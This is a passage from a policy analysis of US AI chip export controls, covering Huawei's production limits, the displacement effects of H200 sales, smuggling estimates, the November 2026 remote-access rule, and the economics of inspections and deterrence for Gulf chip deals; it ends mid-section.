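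Analysts disagree about how scarce the dies are. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and that its advanced capacity could yield tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if used for nothing else. But Huawei also needs that capacity for phones, and Huawei executive Yu Chengdong has said China doesn't have enough for both.

Memory is the tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese makers. Huawei has relied on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before the United States restricted it, and Epoch expects that stockpile to run out in 2026.

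If memory limits Huawei's production, importing H200s doesn't reduce its output, because Huawei still turns all the memory it can get into chips and sells them. The Chinese government also protects Huawei's market. According to Tom's Hardware, it is pushing domestic suppliers to meet up to 80% of demand. A company that has to buy a certain number of Chinese chips will buy them whether or not it gets H200s.

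### How many chips China makes, and how good they are

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025) collected forecasts of Huawei's output and added two scenarios, one deliberately high. Epoch AI has since published its own estimates.

| Estimate of Huawei's output | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 | – |
| SemiAnalysis | 200,000–300,000 | – |
| Council on Foreign Relations, central | 400,000 | 1 million |
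| Council on Foreign Relations, high | 800,000 | 2 million |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Epoch's estimate for Huawei alone is four times the US Commerce Department's figure for all Chinese AI chips, so official statements about Chinese weakness deserve some suspicion. But the comparison with Nvidia changes less than the chip counts do. Even in its high scenario, the Council put Huawei's 2025 output at only about 5% of Nvidia's, measured in computing power.

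Epoch divides its 2026 estimate by the memory the chips use:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, with slower memory that Chinese companies can make
- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs, with stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 Ascend 950DTs, with smuggled HBM

Together these chips have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output, or 6% at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty. The H100 has the same TPP as the H200, so 880,000 of them equal about 230,000 B300s. Epoch assumes that Huawei makes 80% of China's AI compute, which implies a Chinese total of about 290,000 B300s. That is in the upper half of the 167,000 to 334,000 range used in the last section.

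Huawei's rivals need the same scarce inputs. Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, hopes to make 500,000 chips in 2026, but Tom's Hardware points out that this depends on memory supply and SMIC's capacity.

The 950DT is about half as fast as an H100 with 8-bit numbers, though its memory bandwidth is similar. With 4-bit numbers, a B300 is 6.75 times as fast as a 950DT. If a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 $40,000, as Epoch assumes, the B300 provides about 3.4 times as much speed per dollar but the same bandwidth per dollar. Chinese chips are therefore better value for inference than for training, before allowing for their weaker software.

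Epoch expects Huawei's output to remain around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese HBM. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a year by 2030. That is 14 to 20 times its 2026 output, but less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

### Evidence that would separate the two views

| Evidence | If imports mostly displace Chinese chips | If imports mostly add to them | Situation in late 2026 |
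|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's stock | Unsold chips pile up | Chips sell out | The 910C had sold out by August |
| Prices of Chinese chips | Fall when imports arrive | Stay high | Quotes for the 950DT rose 20–50% in two months |
| Factory use | Production lines stand idle | Factories use all the memory they can get | Huawei supplies all it can make |
| Chinese investment | Falls when Washington loosens controls | Grows regardless | Still growing |

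The first three rows support the view that imports add to supply. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) also reports that Chinese chips can't fully replace the H200. The price increase is weaker evidence than it looks, because its main cause was the rising cost of memory. Huawei also has a commercial reason to describe its products as sold out. Figures for unsold stock and factory use would be better evidence than its executives' statements, but Huawei doesn't publish them in enough detail.

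The investment test is harder to apply. Chinese state support for chips grew after the 2022 controls, which fits the claim that controls spur self-sufficiency. But as CSIS notes, the government set up its main chip investment fund in 2014, so much of that investment would probably have happened anyway.

The approval of H200 sales in December 2025 is weak evidence of how large imports of American chips would affect China's drive for self-sufficiency, because Beijing let in so few H200s that Chinese chipmakers barely faced more competition. If access to American chips weakened that drive, investment should have slowed after the approval. Instead, CXMT, China's largest memory maker, went from 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a year later, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited by Epoch. But CXMT had presumably planned much of that expansion before the approval.

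### Why Beijing limits imports

Beijing had resisted American chips before the H200. After Washington agreed in July 2025 to license the H20 again, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" security risks, which the company denied, and officials told companies not to buy the chip. According to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026), Nvidia sold none of the newly licensed H20s and stopped making them.

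The H200 followed a similar course at first. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Wang and Delach's review of the debate in Chinese media, reports that early in 2026 the Chinese government authorised Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to buy 400,000 H200s in total, and considered making buyers take a quota of Chinese chips with every order. By mid-May, no Chinese company had bought any H200s.

Wang and Delach find that both sides of this debate accept that China is short of compute. Those who want to buy argue that the shortage slows training and limits how many people can use Chinese AI. Their opponents make four main points:

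- Washington can cut off supplies at any time, as it did with the H20 in April 2025.
- Imports would take customers from Chinese chipmakers just when they need experience and feedback.
- American chips might contain hidden ways to spy on users or shut the chips down.
- Developers who build on CUDA would find it harder to switch to Chinese chips later.

The second and fourth points are Huang's argument from the Chinese side. American supporters of sales and Chinese opponents of purchases agree that imports would hold back Chinese chipmakers, and the Chinese officials probably know those companies better than anyone in Washington does. Their agreement is some of the best evidence for selling. But officials who believe this will also block the imports, so the strategy works only as far as Beijing allows.

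Brookings compares the policy with China's treatment of payment cards. The government kept Visa and Mastercard, which had better networks, out of its domestic market for years while the Chinese company UnionPay caught up. Brookings adds that officials may care less about having the best AI models than about spreading good ones through the economy. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent have different interests from the government because they compete with Huawei in cloud computing and would rather not depend on it for chips.

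In December 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations called China's refusal of chips such as the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better ones. The US then offered better chips, and China still kept most of them out. China was more likely protecting its own chipmakers than holding out for Blackwells, given that it accepted a severe shortage for most of a year.

Beijing's screening also affects displacement. If officials admit H200s only for work that Chinese chips do badly, such as training, the imports will replace few Chinese chips. An assessor should therefore expect the chips Beijing admits to cause less displacement than imports would in an open market.

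### Would China have supplied the Gulf?

Supporters of the Gulf agreements argued that Huawei would supply the chips if Washington refused. Xu Zhijun, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said at a press round table that the company could not meet demand at home and had no plans for a full expansion abroad, though it had supplied a few countries in very small quantities (虎嗅网, *华为轮值董事长：晟腾中国份额已超英伟达，当前瓶颈是供货*, 2026).

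The amounts in the UAE agreement make the claim even harder to believe. The reported 500,000 Nvidia chips a year are equivalent to about 1.25 million H100s, and Huawei's entire 2026 output would cover only 70% of that. Matching even the two licences of November 2025, which together covered the equivalent of 175,000 H100s, would have taken 20% of Huawei's 2026 output. Beijing could have ordered Huawei to send that many chips, but Chinese developers would have gone without them.

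A small, symbolic deal is more plausible. Huawei has explored markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Xu also said that Huawei serves foreign customers who can't buy chips elsewhere, and the Gulf states would be in that position if Washington refused them. A few thousand Ascends could have given Huawei a foothold, which matters to an assessor who cares about partners' loyalties. But Chinese chips would have replaced at most a few percent of the compute in the agreements.

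This could change, because Xu expects the world's supply of AI chips to catch up with demand around 2029, and China's supply to do so somewhat later. A Gulf deal signed in 2030 might face real competition from Huawei.

### Statistical studies of earlier controls

Economists have tried to measure how controls affect the companies on each side. *Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York staff report, compares American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under US export controls with similar companies that had no such customers, before and after the controls.

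The affected suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including some that the controls did not cover. They did not replace these customers with new ones in the United States or friendly countries. Their share prices fell about 2.5% relative to what market movements predicted, a total loss of $130 billion. Their profits, employment and bank borrowing also declined.

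These results support the claim that controls cost American companies business, but they probably overstate the cost of refusing AI chips to China in 2026. Nvidia often has customers elsewhere waiting for everything it can make, while most of the suppliers in these results did not. In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia's revenue was more than double that of a year earlier, even though licensed H200s for China made up less than 1% of its data-centre revenue, according to 虎嗅网. A fall in share prices also reflects the losses investors expect, which may differ from the sales a company actually loses.

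*Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling* (Han, Jiang and Mei, 2024) used patent citations to measure how far the two countries' technologies had separated in each field. More separation went with more Chinese patents, but also with lower productivity and market value among Chinese companies. Chinese companies may have invented more because they could borrow less U.S. technology.

The study covers roughly the first two decades of the century, so it can't show the effects of the 2022 controls. It also finds only associations, and Chinese industrial policy could have caused both the separation and the extra patents. Neither study counts chips, so neither can be used to estimate a displacement rate. They are more useful as reasons not to treat patent counts as proof that controls backfired, or Nvidia's lost Chinese sales as a measure of the harm from refusing exports.

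### Foreign availability and the supercomputer controls of the 1990s

American officials faced a similar question long before AI chips. Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, an export control could be unjustified if the goods had "foreign availability". Officials had to show that a non-American source actually offered the restricted country goods of comparable quality, in quantities large enough to make the control ineffective. The President could still keep the control on national security grounds.

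The best-known application of this kind of reasoning was to supercomputers. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the US government, compared the lowest level of performance that the government could still control with the level that important military uses needed. Machines below the controllable level were already too small, cheap and common to track, so controls made sense only if that level was lower than the one the military uses needed.

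The study measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a forerunner of TPP. It found that machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable and projected that this level would reach 7,000 by 1997. Many important American military applications ran on machines of about 7,000 MTOPS, or of 10,000 and above. The gap between uncontrollable machines and those used for these applications was therefore narrow, and it was shrinking as the uncontrollable machines got faster. From 1996, the government let civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia have machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, but set the limit for military buyers at 2,000. By 2002, it had raised the general threshold for these countries to 190,000.

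GAO criticised the study in 1998 for offering too little evidence that the machines were uncontrollable, and for not examining what countries of concern could do with them. The machines were also mostly American, so although their wide distribution was a reason to doubt that controls would work, it did not prove that a foreign company could have supplied them.

An assessor should ask for evidence of both the quality and the quantity of AI chips a buyer could get anyway, and compare that supply with what a particular use needs. Huawei's 950DT has a total processing performance (TPP) of about 8,000, well above the 4,800 at which the main US control begins. On quality alone, it is already an alternative to the weakest controlled chips, but Huawei can't make enough 950DTs to replace large imports.

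For AI, however, officials have to compare clusters rather than single machines. In the 1990s they judged single machines, and the old thresholds became much less effective as users learned to link cheap computers together. China already makes enough chips for a military project that needs tens of thousands of them, provided the government gives it priority. Refusing to sell China H200s can't reliably prevent such a project, though it can mean that the project leaves less compute for everyone else in China who needs it. Huawei's output is much less adequate for clusters of several hundred thousand chips, and there controls can still make a large difference.

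### The effect of 100,000 chips over five years

Suppose the United States makes a one-time sale of 100,000 H200s to China. At displacement rates of 10%, 50% and 90%, the sale adds 90,000, 50,000 and 10,000 chips, respectively, to China's supply in the first year. The figures here convert Chinese chips into the number of H200s that would give the same performance.

The case for selling depends on what happens later. Suppose that each Chinese chip displaced in the first year reduces Chinese output by k chips in each of the next four years, because Huawei has less revenue and fewer customers to learn from. If r is the displacement rate, the total added over five years is:

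100,000 × (1 − r − 4kr)

| Displacement in first year | Added in first year | Added over five years, k = 0 | Added over five years, k = 0.25 | Value of k at which the sale adds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90,000 | 90,000 | 80,000 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 10,000 | 10,000 | −80,000 | 0.03 |

At 10% displacement, the sale increases Chinese compute unless each lost Huawei chip reduces later output by more than two chips every year, which is hard to believe. At 90%, even a tiny reduction in later output is enough for the sale to lower China's total compute.

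Lost revenue alone probably wouldn't make k large. Displacing 90,000 H200s' worth of Chinese chips would cost Huawei the sale of about 180,000 950DTs, worth $3.6 billion at Epoch's assumed price. The Chinese government could replace that money. It is providing as much as $70 billion in support for chipmaking, according to Wang and Delach. The experience Huawei gains when demanding customers use its chips would be harder to replace.

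The five-year total also counts a chip today as equal to one in 2030. By the fifth year, most developers will have stopped training leading models on H200s, while any damage to Huawei could last. With k at 0.25 and displacement at 50%, China would make 12,500 fewer chips that year. Someone worried about a war over Taiwan in 2027 should therefore give most weight to the first-year column, and someone worried about Huawei's position in the 2030s should give more to the later losses.

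The evidence from 2026 fits the 10% row best for Chinese-made chips, since Huawei could sell everything it made. Any smuggled or rented chips that the sales replaced would add to that 10%. But displacement should rise as China makes more memory. If the United States sold 100,000 chips every year and displacement rose from 10% to 90% in equal steps, the sales would add 250,000 chips over five years, not counting any effect on later output. China would get 160,000 of them in the first two years, when its shortage is worst. A government that wanted to take customers from Huawei would do better to sell later, once Huawei had chips to spare, but by then Beijing would have even less reason to let the imports in.

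## Valuing security conditions and enforcement

Chips sold to a Gulf company strengthen China only if someone passes them on, or if Chinese developers use them where they are. Governments attach conditions to a sale to prevent this. To value a condition, an assessor compares the sale with the same sale on tighter terms:

Value of a condition = chips it stops from leaking × harm per leaked chip − cost of the condition

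A chip leaks if its computing power reaches someone the exporting government meant to exclude. The cost of a security condition includes inspectors' pay, delays and whatever the buyer demands for accepting it. The benefit includes only leakage that would have happened without the condition, so a condition that cuts leakage from 20% to 5% of the chips prevents three times as much as one that cuts it from 10% to 5%.

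Some conditions don't prevent leakage. For example, the American laboratory test for H200s bound for China confirms how powerful the chips are, but it can't show where they go afterwards. According to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, other terms of the H200 licences, including a ban on using the chips outside China, address leakage.

### Four routes and the conditions that address them

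| Route | Main conditions | What they cost | How they can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical diversion | Inspections, location checks | Staff, access to sites, changes to chips or software | The buyer prepares for visits or keeps chips offline |
| Remote access | Customer screening, limits on rented capacity | Lost customers, checks on who owns them | Shell companies, many small contracts |
| Theft of AI models | Cyber security rules | Slower and dearer operation | Insiders, unknown software flaws |
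| Pressure by the host government | US operation of the site | Less local investment and control | The host still controls the land, the police and the power |

Inspectors can look for diverted chips by checking a random sample. If 5% are missing and inspectors check 60 serial numbers, the chance that they find all 60 in place is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. If only 1% are missing, they need to check about 300 for the same chance. But a buyer who knows the inspection date can borrow servers from another site or fill the racks with stand-ins. BIS has also had trouble inspecting licensed buyers in China at all.

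A location check uses a chip's response time to limit how far away it can be. A trusted server in Abu Dhabi sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away, which rules out China, more than 2,000 kilometres from the server. A slow connection can make a nearby chip seem distant, but faking a nearby location requires extracting the chip's key. The buyer can also disconnect the chip, so the terms have to specify what happens when one stops answering. Passing the check doesn't rule out remote use by a customer in Beijing.

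To keep Chinese users from renting its capacity, a data centre has to find out who its customers are and who owns them, or cap how much it rents to certain countries. Honest operators lose business and pay for the checks, while dishonest ones can rent to a new company that has no visible link to China and then rents the capacity on to Chinese users.

Chip counts are a poor guide to the risk of AI model theft. Someone who copies a finished model gets the result of all the compute used to train it, and may need only a few servers to run it. A model with 3 trillion parameters takes up about 3 terabytes at one byte each, which fits on a portable drive. A thief could copy it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in less than seven hours. If the site limited its outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second, copying would take four weeks, but the limit would also slow legitimate work and would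 not stop an employee from carrying the model out on a drive.

The simplest protection is to keep the best models away from the site. No export rule now requires this, because BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which included controls on model weights.

American staff can refuse an improper request from the host government, but they live under its laws, and it can cut off their electricity. Limiting how much of a company's compute is in any one country reduces the damage from a seizure. For most countries, the Diffusion Rule would have capped that share at 7%, so a single seizure there could not have taken more than that.

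### How many chips leak to China

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimates that 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand, so the central figure is little more than an informed guess.

Trade statistics offer a second way to estimate smuggling. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis by Juniewicz for Epoch AI, compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $34,000 per chip, the average for one large Southeast Asian importer, the $3.2 billion difference would buy roughly 95,000 chips. This estimate covers two years of China's trade with only one country.

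SemiAnalysis gives much higher figures. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026) originally stated that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts had ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converted this into a chip count, which implies one kilowatt per chip. Lennart Heim's estimate for the Abu Dhabi campus allowed two kilowatts per B200, and at that rate 1.5 gigawatts would power about 750,000 chips. The SemiAnalysis figure appears to cover several years, so it may not be far from IFP's assumption that China would smuggle in 280,000 B300-equivalents during 2026.

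The 1.5 gigawatts come from SemiAnalysis's own database, but the firm later published some of the evidence. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that China records 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records shipping to China. Part of the gap is innocent, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it sent them. A server that travels through Malaysia therefore counts as an import from Taiwan in China's figures, but as an export to Malaysia in Taiwan's. Licensed H200s, which travel through the United States, widen the gap in the same way.

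The category also includes ordinary servers that need no licence. The price is stronger evidence, because servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. Nanos and colleagues estimate this trade at a minimum of about $11 billion in 2026. If a typical server cost $400,000 and held eight chips, that would be about 220,000 chips. They believe even more chips reach China from the United States itself.

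| Source | Period | What it measures | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | All smuggled chips | 140,000 (10,000 to several hundred thousand) |
| Juniewicz | 2024–25 | Gap in trade records, Malaysia only | 95,000 |
| Nanos and colleagues | 2026 | Value of suspicious server trade | 220,000 or more |
| Patel and colleagues | Probably several years | Power demand of restricted chips in China | 750,000 or more |

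The conversions into chips for the last three rows are rough. All the estimates of smuggling are indirect, but they are all large, and the later ones are mostly higher.

Seizures are tiny by comparison. In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport stopped 72 servers worth 16.7 million Singapore dollars that were falsely declared as computer components, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports another case in October. Together the two shipments were worth about 25 million US dollars, or 0.2% of the $11 billion.

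Prosecutors have pursued some bigger cases. In March 2026, they charged a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. In that case, a Bangkok company reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, points out that the servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. In Singapore, the head of Aperia, an official Nvidia partner, has pleaded not guilty to running a smuggling operation.

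Restricted chips have also turned up in China. An Israeli security firm reportedly found 32 B300s in the networks of state-owned China Telecom in October 2026. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research group C4ADS, uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace restricted chips, including some that universities acquired.

In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of any diversion. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). Few people still dispute that smuggling happens, but they disagree about how much.

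### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company whose former executive had a relationship with Huang, is suspected of smuggling chips and also provides large-scale remote access to them. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, for at least $4.6 billion. It put servers in Southeast Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, reportedly letting them use Blackwell chips they could not legally buy.

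Renting chips was generally legal as long as neither their owner nor the owner's ultimate parent was headquartered in China. Screening Megaspeed as a customer would still have raised questions. Alibaba reportedly lent the company money and took its Malaysian business as collateral. New York Times reporters found two employees when they visited its Singapore office in 2025.

The evidence of smuggling is weaker. In late 2025, Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request, found about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000. Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters or officials that they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

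The share of Megaspeed's chip purchases that physically leaked to China is 37% if all 50,000 missing chips went there and zero if none did. Either way, the rate would be much higher if remote use by Chinese companies counted as leakage, because renting to them was Megaspeed's main business.

The case also shows how much the timing of an inspection matters. With 37% of the chips missing, a random check of only ten would have had a 99% chance of detecting at least one missing chip. But the audit came two years after the imports began, and even a complete count in 2026 can't establish where every chip was in 2025.

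Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. If so, counting chips by location or owner greatly understates the compute Chinese developers can use.

### The November 2026 rule

Remote access was legal because BIS had concluded in 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, and had reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. In May 2025 BIS warned that renting chips to Chinese companies for AI training could break other rules, but it did not require a licence in advance.

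Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will provide a "significant" volume of compute to companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. The test is where the customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a Singapore subsidiary.

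"Significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) above 12 million:

- 12,000,000 / 60,000 = 200 B300s
- 12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758 H200s

A limit of 200 B300s, which cost $8 million at $40,000 each, is very low for companies that train leading models on many thousands of chips. It applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting a cluster between two linked buildings. A Chinese company could still rent 190 B300s from each of 50 unconnected operators. Those 9,500 chips would be awkward for training one large model but could run models for many users.

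The rule also covers later changes of use. Morrison Foerster explains that an operator that bought its chips for Malaysian customers needs a licence before it rents more than the limit to Chinese customers. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt, so officials have the difficult job of telling whether a company such as ByteDance is using a cluster for recommendations or for training a language model.

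A separate part of the rule addresses physical diversion. Exporters now need a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the exporter files reports. The United States may also penalise countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting their exports to America.

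Data centres that already rented significant compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". Some shipments already on their way had a 30-day grace period. BIS reviews applications case by case, so the number of licences it grants will determine how strict the rule is in practice.

Companies reacted before those deadlines. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Super Micro told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders. Data centre owners with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks have paused loans for such projects. So far, the delays that Chinese laboratories have reported are mostly ones they expect, such as the slower releases that Moonshot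 fears.

### Is it better to ban remote access or watch it?

Patel and colleagues think renting to Chinese companies outside China has advantages for the United States. American companies earn the profits, and Washington can monitor what the customers do and cut them off almost instantly. Chinese companies also have slightly less reason to use domestic chips.

This argument has two problems. A developer that loses access keeps the model it has already trained, and monitoring helps only if someone does it. In July 2026, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had used GB300s in Thailand, probably for training, but the company had already released Kimi K3 by then, so it was too late to stop that model.

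Still, the rule's effect depends on what Chinese companies do when they can no longer rent chips. Suppose a smuggled chip is twice as valuable to China as a rented one because nobody can switch it off. If the rule removes 100,000 rented chips and Chinese companies smuggle in 30,000 more, China loses the equivalent of 40,000 rented chips (100,000 − 2 × 30,000). If they smuggle in 50,000 more, the rule has no net effect, and beyond that it leaves China better off.

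In the short run, Chinese companies will probably replace less than half of what they lose, because the halt in shipments to Southeast Asia also disrupts the main smuggling routes. But *Chinese smugglers turn to Europe as Nvidia ends shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) reports that smugglers are already looking for new routes.

### Bills before Congress

The November rule controls the shipment and transfer of chips abroad, which leaves a large gap. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, could close that gap by extending export control law to remote access, and a later administration could not repeal the Act without Congress.

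The Chip Security Act addresses physical diversion. As introduced in May 2025, it would require controlled chips to have a location-verification mechanism before export, and exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. This could alert officials to diversion that the November rule would miss, since a licence application describes only where the buyer says the chips will go. Location checks would not address remote access, so the two bills complement each other.

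Patel and colleagues would prefer something like the MATCH Act, a proposal to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. It would limit how many chips China can make but would not stop leakage of American chips. Supporters will have to reintroduce any of the three bills that has not become law by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### Leakage from a Gulf deal

Under the reported terms of the UAE agreement, G42 would receive 100,000 of 500,000 chips a year. The table shows the effect of different illustrative leakage rates. There is no public evidence that G42 has diverted any of these chips. The last column adds the leaked chips to China's total in IFP's model, with smuggling from elsewhere at 4% and each leaked chip counted as one B300.

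| Share of G42's chips that leaks | Leaked chips a year | Share of all 500,000 | US compute advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 11.7 |
| 5% | 5,000 | 1% | 11.5 |
| 20% | 20,000 | 4% | 11.2 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 10% | 10.5 |

Even 50% leakage would amount to less than a fifth of the 280,000 B300-equivalents that IFP assumes China smuggles in anyway. If the aim is to preserve the overall American lead, leakage from G42 is therefore a fairly small part of the case against the deal. It matters more if the leaked chips all go to one military laboratory.

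If the American companies that run the other 400,000 chips unknowingly rented 2% of them to Chinese customers, that would be 8,000 chips, more than G42 would leak at 5%. The November rule's limit on remote access applies worldwide, so it should cover both groups of chips, even though the UAE is not one of the five countries that need licences for every buyer.

Suppose G42 would buy 100,000 chips at $40,000 each, and 20% of them would leak. Inspections and location checks that cost $150 million a year and cut leakage to 5% would keep 15,000 chips from leaking, at a cost of $10,000 per chip. Refusing to sell to G42 would prevent all 20,000 leaks but give up $4 billion in sales, or $200,000 for each chip kept from leaking.

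With those numbers, tighter terms are much better value than refusal. But the comparison assumes that nobody else would buy the chips. If American companies would buy every chip Nvidia can make, refusing G42 loses almost no sales and stops more leakage than the inspections do.

### When the threat of punishment is strong enough

Inspections prevent leakage mainly by making buyers fear the consequences of being caught. A buyer who cares only about money will divert chips if the gain exceeds the chance of being caught multiplied by what the buyer would then lose.

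A hypothetical buyer could divert 20,000 chips for an extra profit of $20,000 each, or $400 million. If caught, the buyer would lose next year's delivery of 100,000 chips, which would have earned $10,000 each, or $1 billion. Diversion pays only if the chance of being caught is below 40%. If the profit on each diverted chip rises to $50,000, diversion pays unless detection is certain. A $50,000 profit is plausible, given the unofficial Chinese price of about $115,000 per H200, server included. Tighter controls raise the unofficial price, so they also need stronger enforcement.

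Adding inspectors raises the chance of detection, but a small increase in a very small staff may achieve little. Suppose there are 1,000 data centres to check and each inspector can visit 25 a year. With ten inspectors, each site has a 25% chance of a visit, which is too low to deter the buyer in the first example. With twenty, the chance is 50%, which is enough if every visit to a guilty site exposes the diversion. Real buyers differ in what they stand to gain, so deterrence would rise more gradually than in this example.

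Fines work best against established companies. In February 2026 the American equipment maker Applied Materials paid the legal maximum of $252 million, twice the value of its illegal shipments to China's SMIC. A shell company can close before anyone fines it, so the only effective threat may be to withhold future chips from its suppliers or its host country.

That threat weakens as deliveries run out and has no force after the last one. It also depends on whether the buyer believes it. If the buyer in the first example thinks there is only a 50% chance that Washington would stop the next delivery, the expected loss falls by half, and the chance of detection has to exceed 80% instead of 40%. For G42, the threat should be strongest before April 2027, when its licence-free access expires. A long renewal with no conditions would remove most of the threat.

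A new government may also stop enforcing a condition. Suppose inspections prevent 15,000 chips from leaking each year for five years, or 75,000 in all. If there is a 30% chance that a new government ends the inspections after two years, the expected total falls to 2 × 15,000 + 0.7 × 3 × 15,000 = 61,500.

Enforcement can change without an election too. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. Two months later, it suspended the rule in return for China suspending its own new export controls. The rule is now suspended until January 2027. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, Rhodium Group considers a policy of strict enforcement and one of bargaining with China over technology controls, and thinks something in between is more likely.

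The Commerce Department, which has to enforce the November rule, may resist it. BIS said in its announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Chris McGuire called this unprecedented and took it as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted publication to the end, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

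An assessor should give less credit to a condition that needs years of official effort than to one that works from the day of delivery. Sending fewer chips in each batch, or keeping the best AI models off the site, reduces the possible loss even if the next administration never inspects it.

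## Allowing for commercial and strategic reasons that are not stated

Officials who approve a chip deal may know things that outsiders don't. The Commerce Department still has not published the security conditions of the Gulf licences. In 2025, Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* suggested that the administration might not have settled some crucial details when it announced the deals. A deal that looks bad on public information might have a good undisclosed reason, or a worse one than outsiders suspect.

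### What officials may be hiding

| Possible hidden reason | Effect on the case for a deal | Would it leave public signs? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, such as a source the deal protects | Could justify it | Rarely |
| A side agreement, such as use of a military base | Could justify it | Often, once the partner acts on it |
| Trade bargaining, such as chips for rare earths or lower tariffs | Could justify it if the other side delivers | Usually, because trade or tariffs change |
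| A weak negotiating position | Excuses poor terms, but doesn't make the deal better than refusing | Sometimes |
| Company lobbying | Weakens it, unless the company's arguments are right | Often, through disclosures and leaks |
| Officials' private interests | Weakens any argument that relies on trusting the officials | Sometimes, through leaks and lawsuits |

A deal can have several unstated reasons behind it. Outsiders have suggested a few benefits that Washington might have had in mind for the Gulf agreements. Just Security mentions speculation that the Gulf states invested in American AI to secure American military protection, which would give Washington influence over them. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* proposes that Gulf money could pay for American cloud companies' data centres in poorer countries, on the model of Microsoft and G42's investment in Kenya.

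### Break-even value

An assessor can't put a price on a secret, but can work out how valuable it would have to be:

Break-even value = known value of the best alternative − known value of the deal

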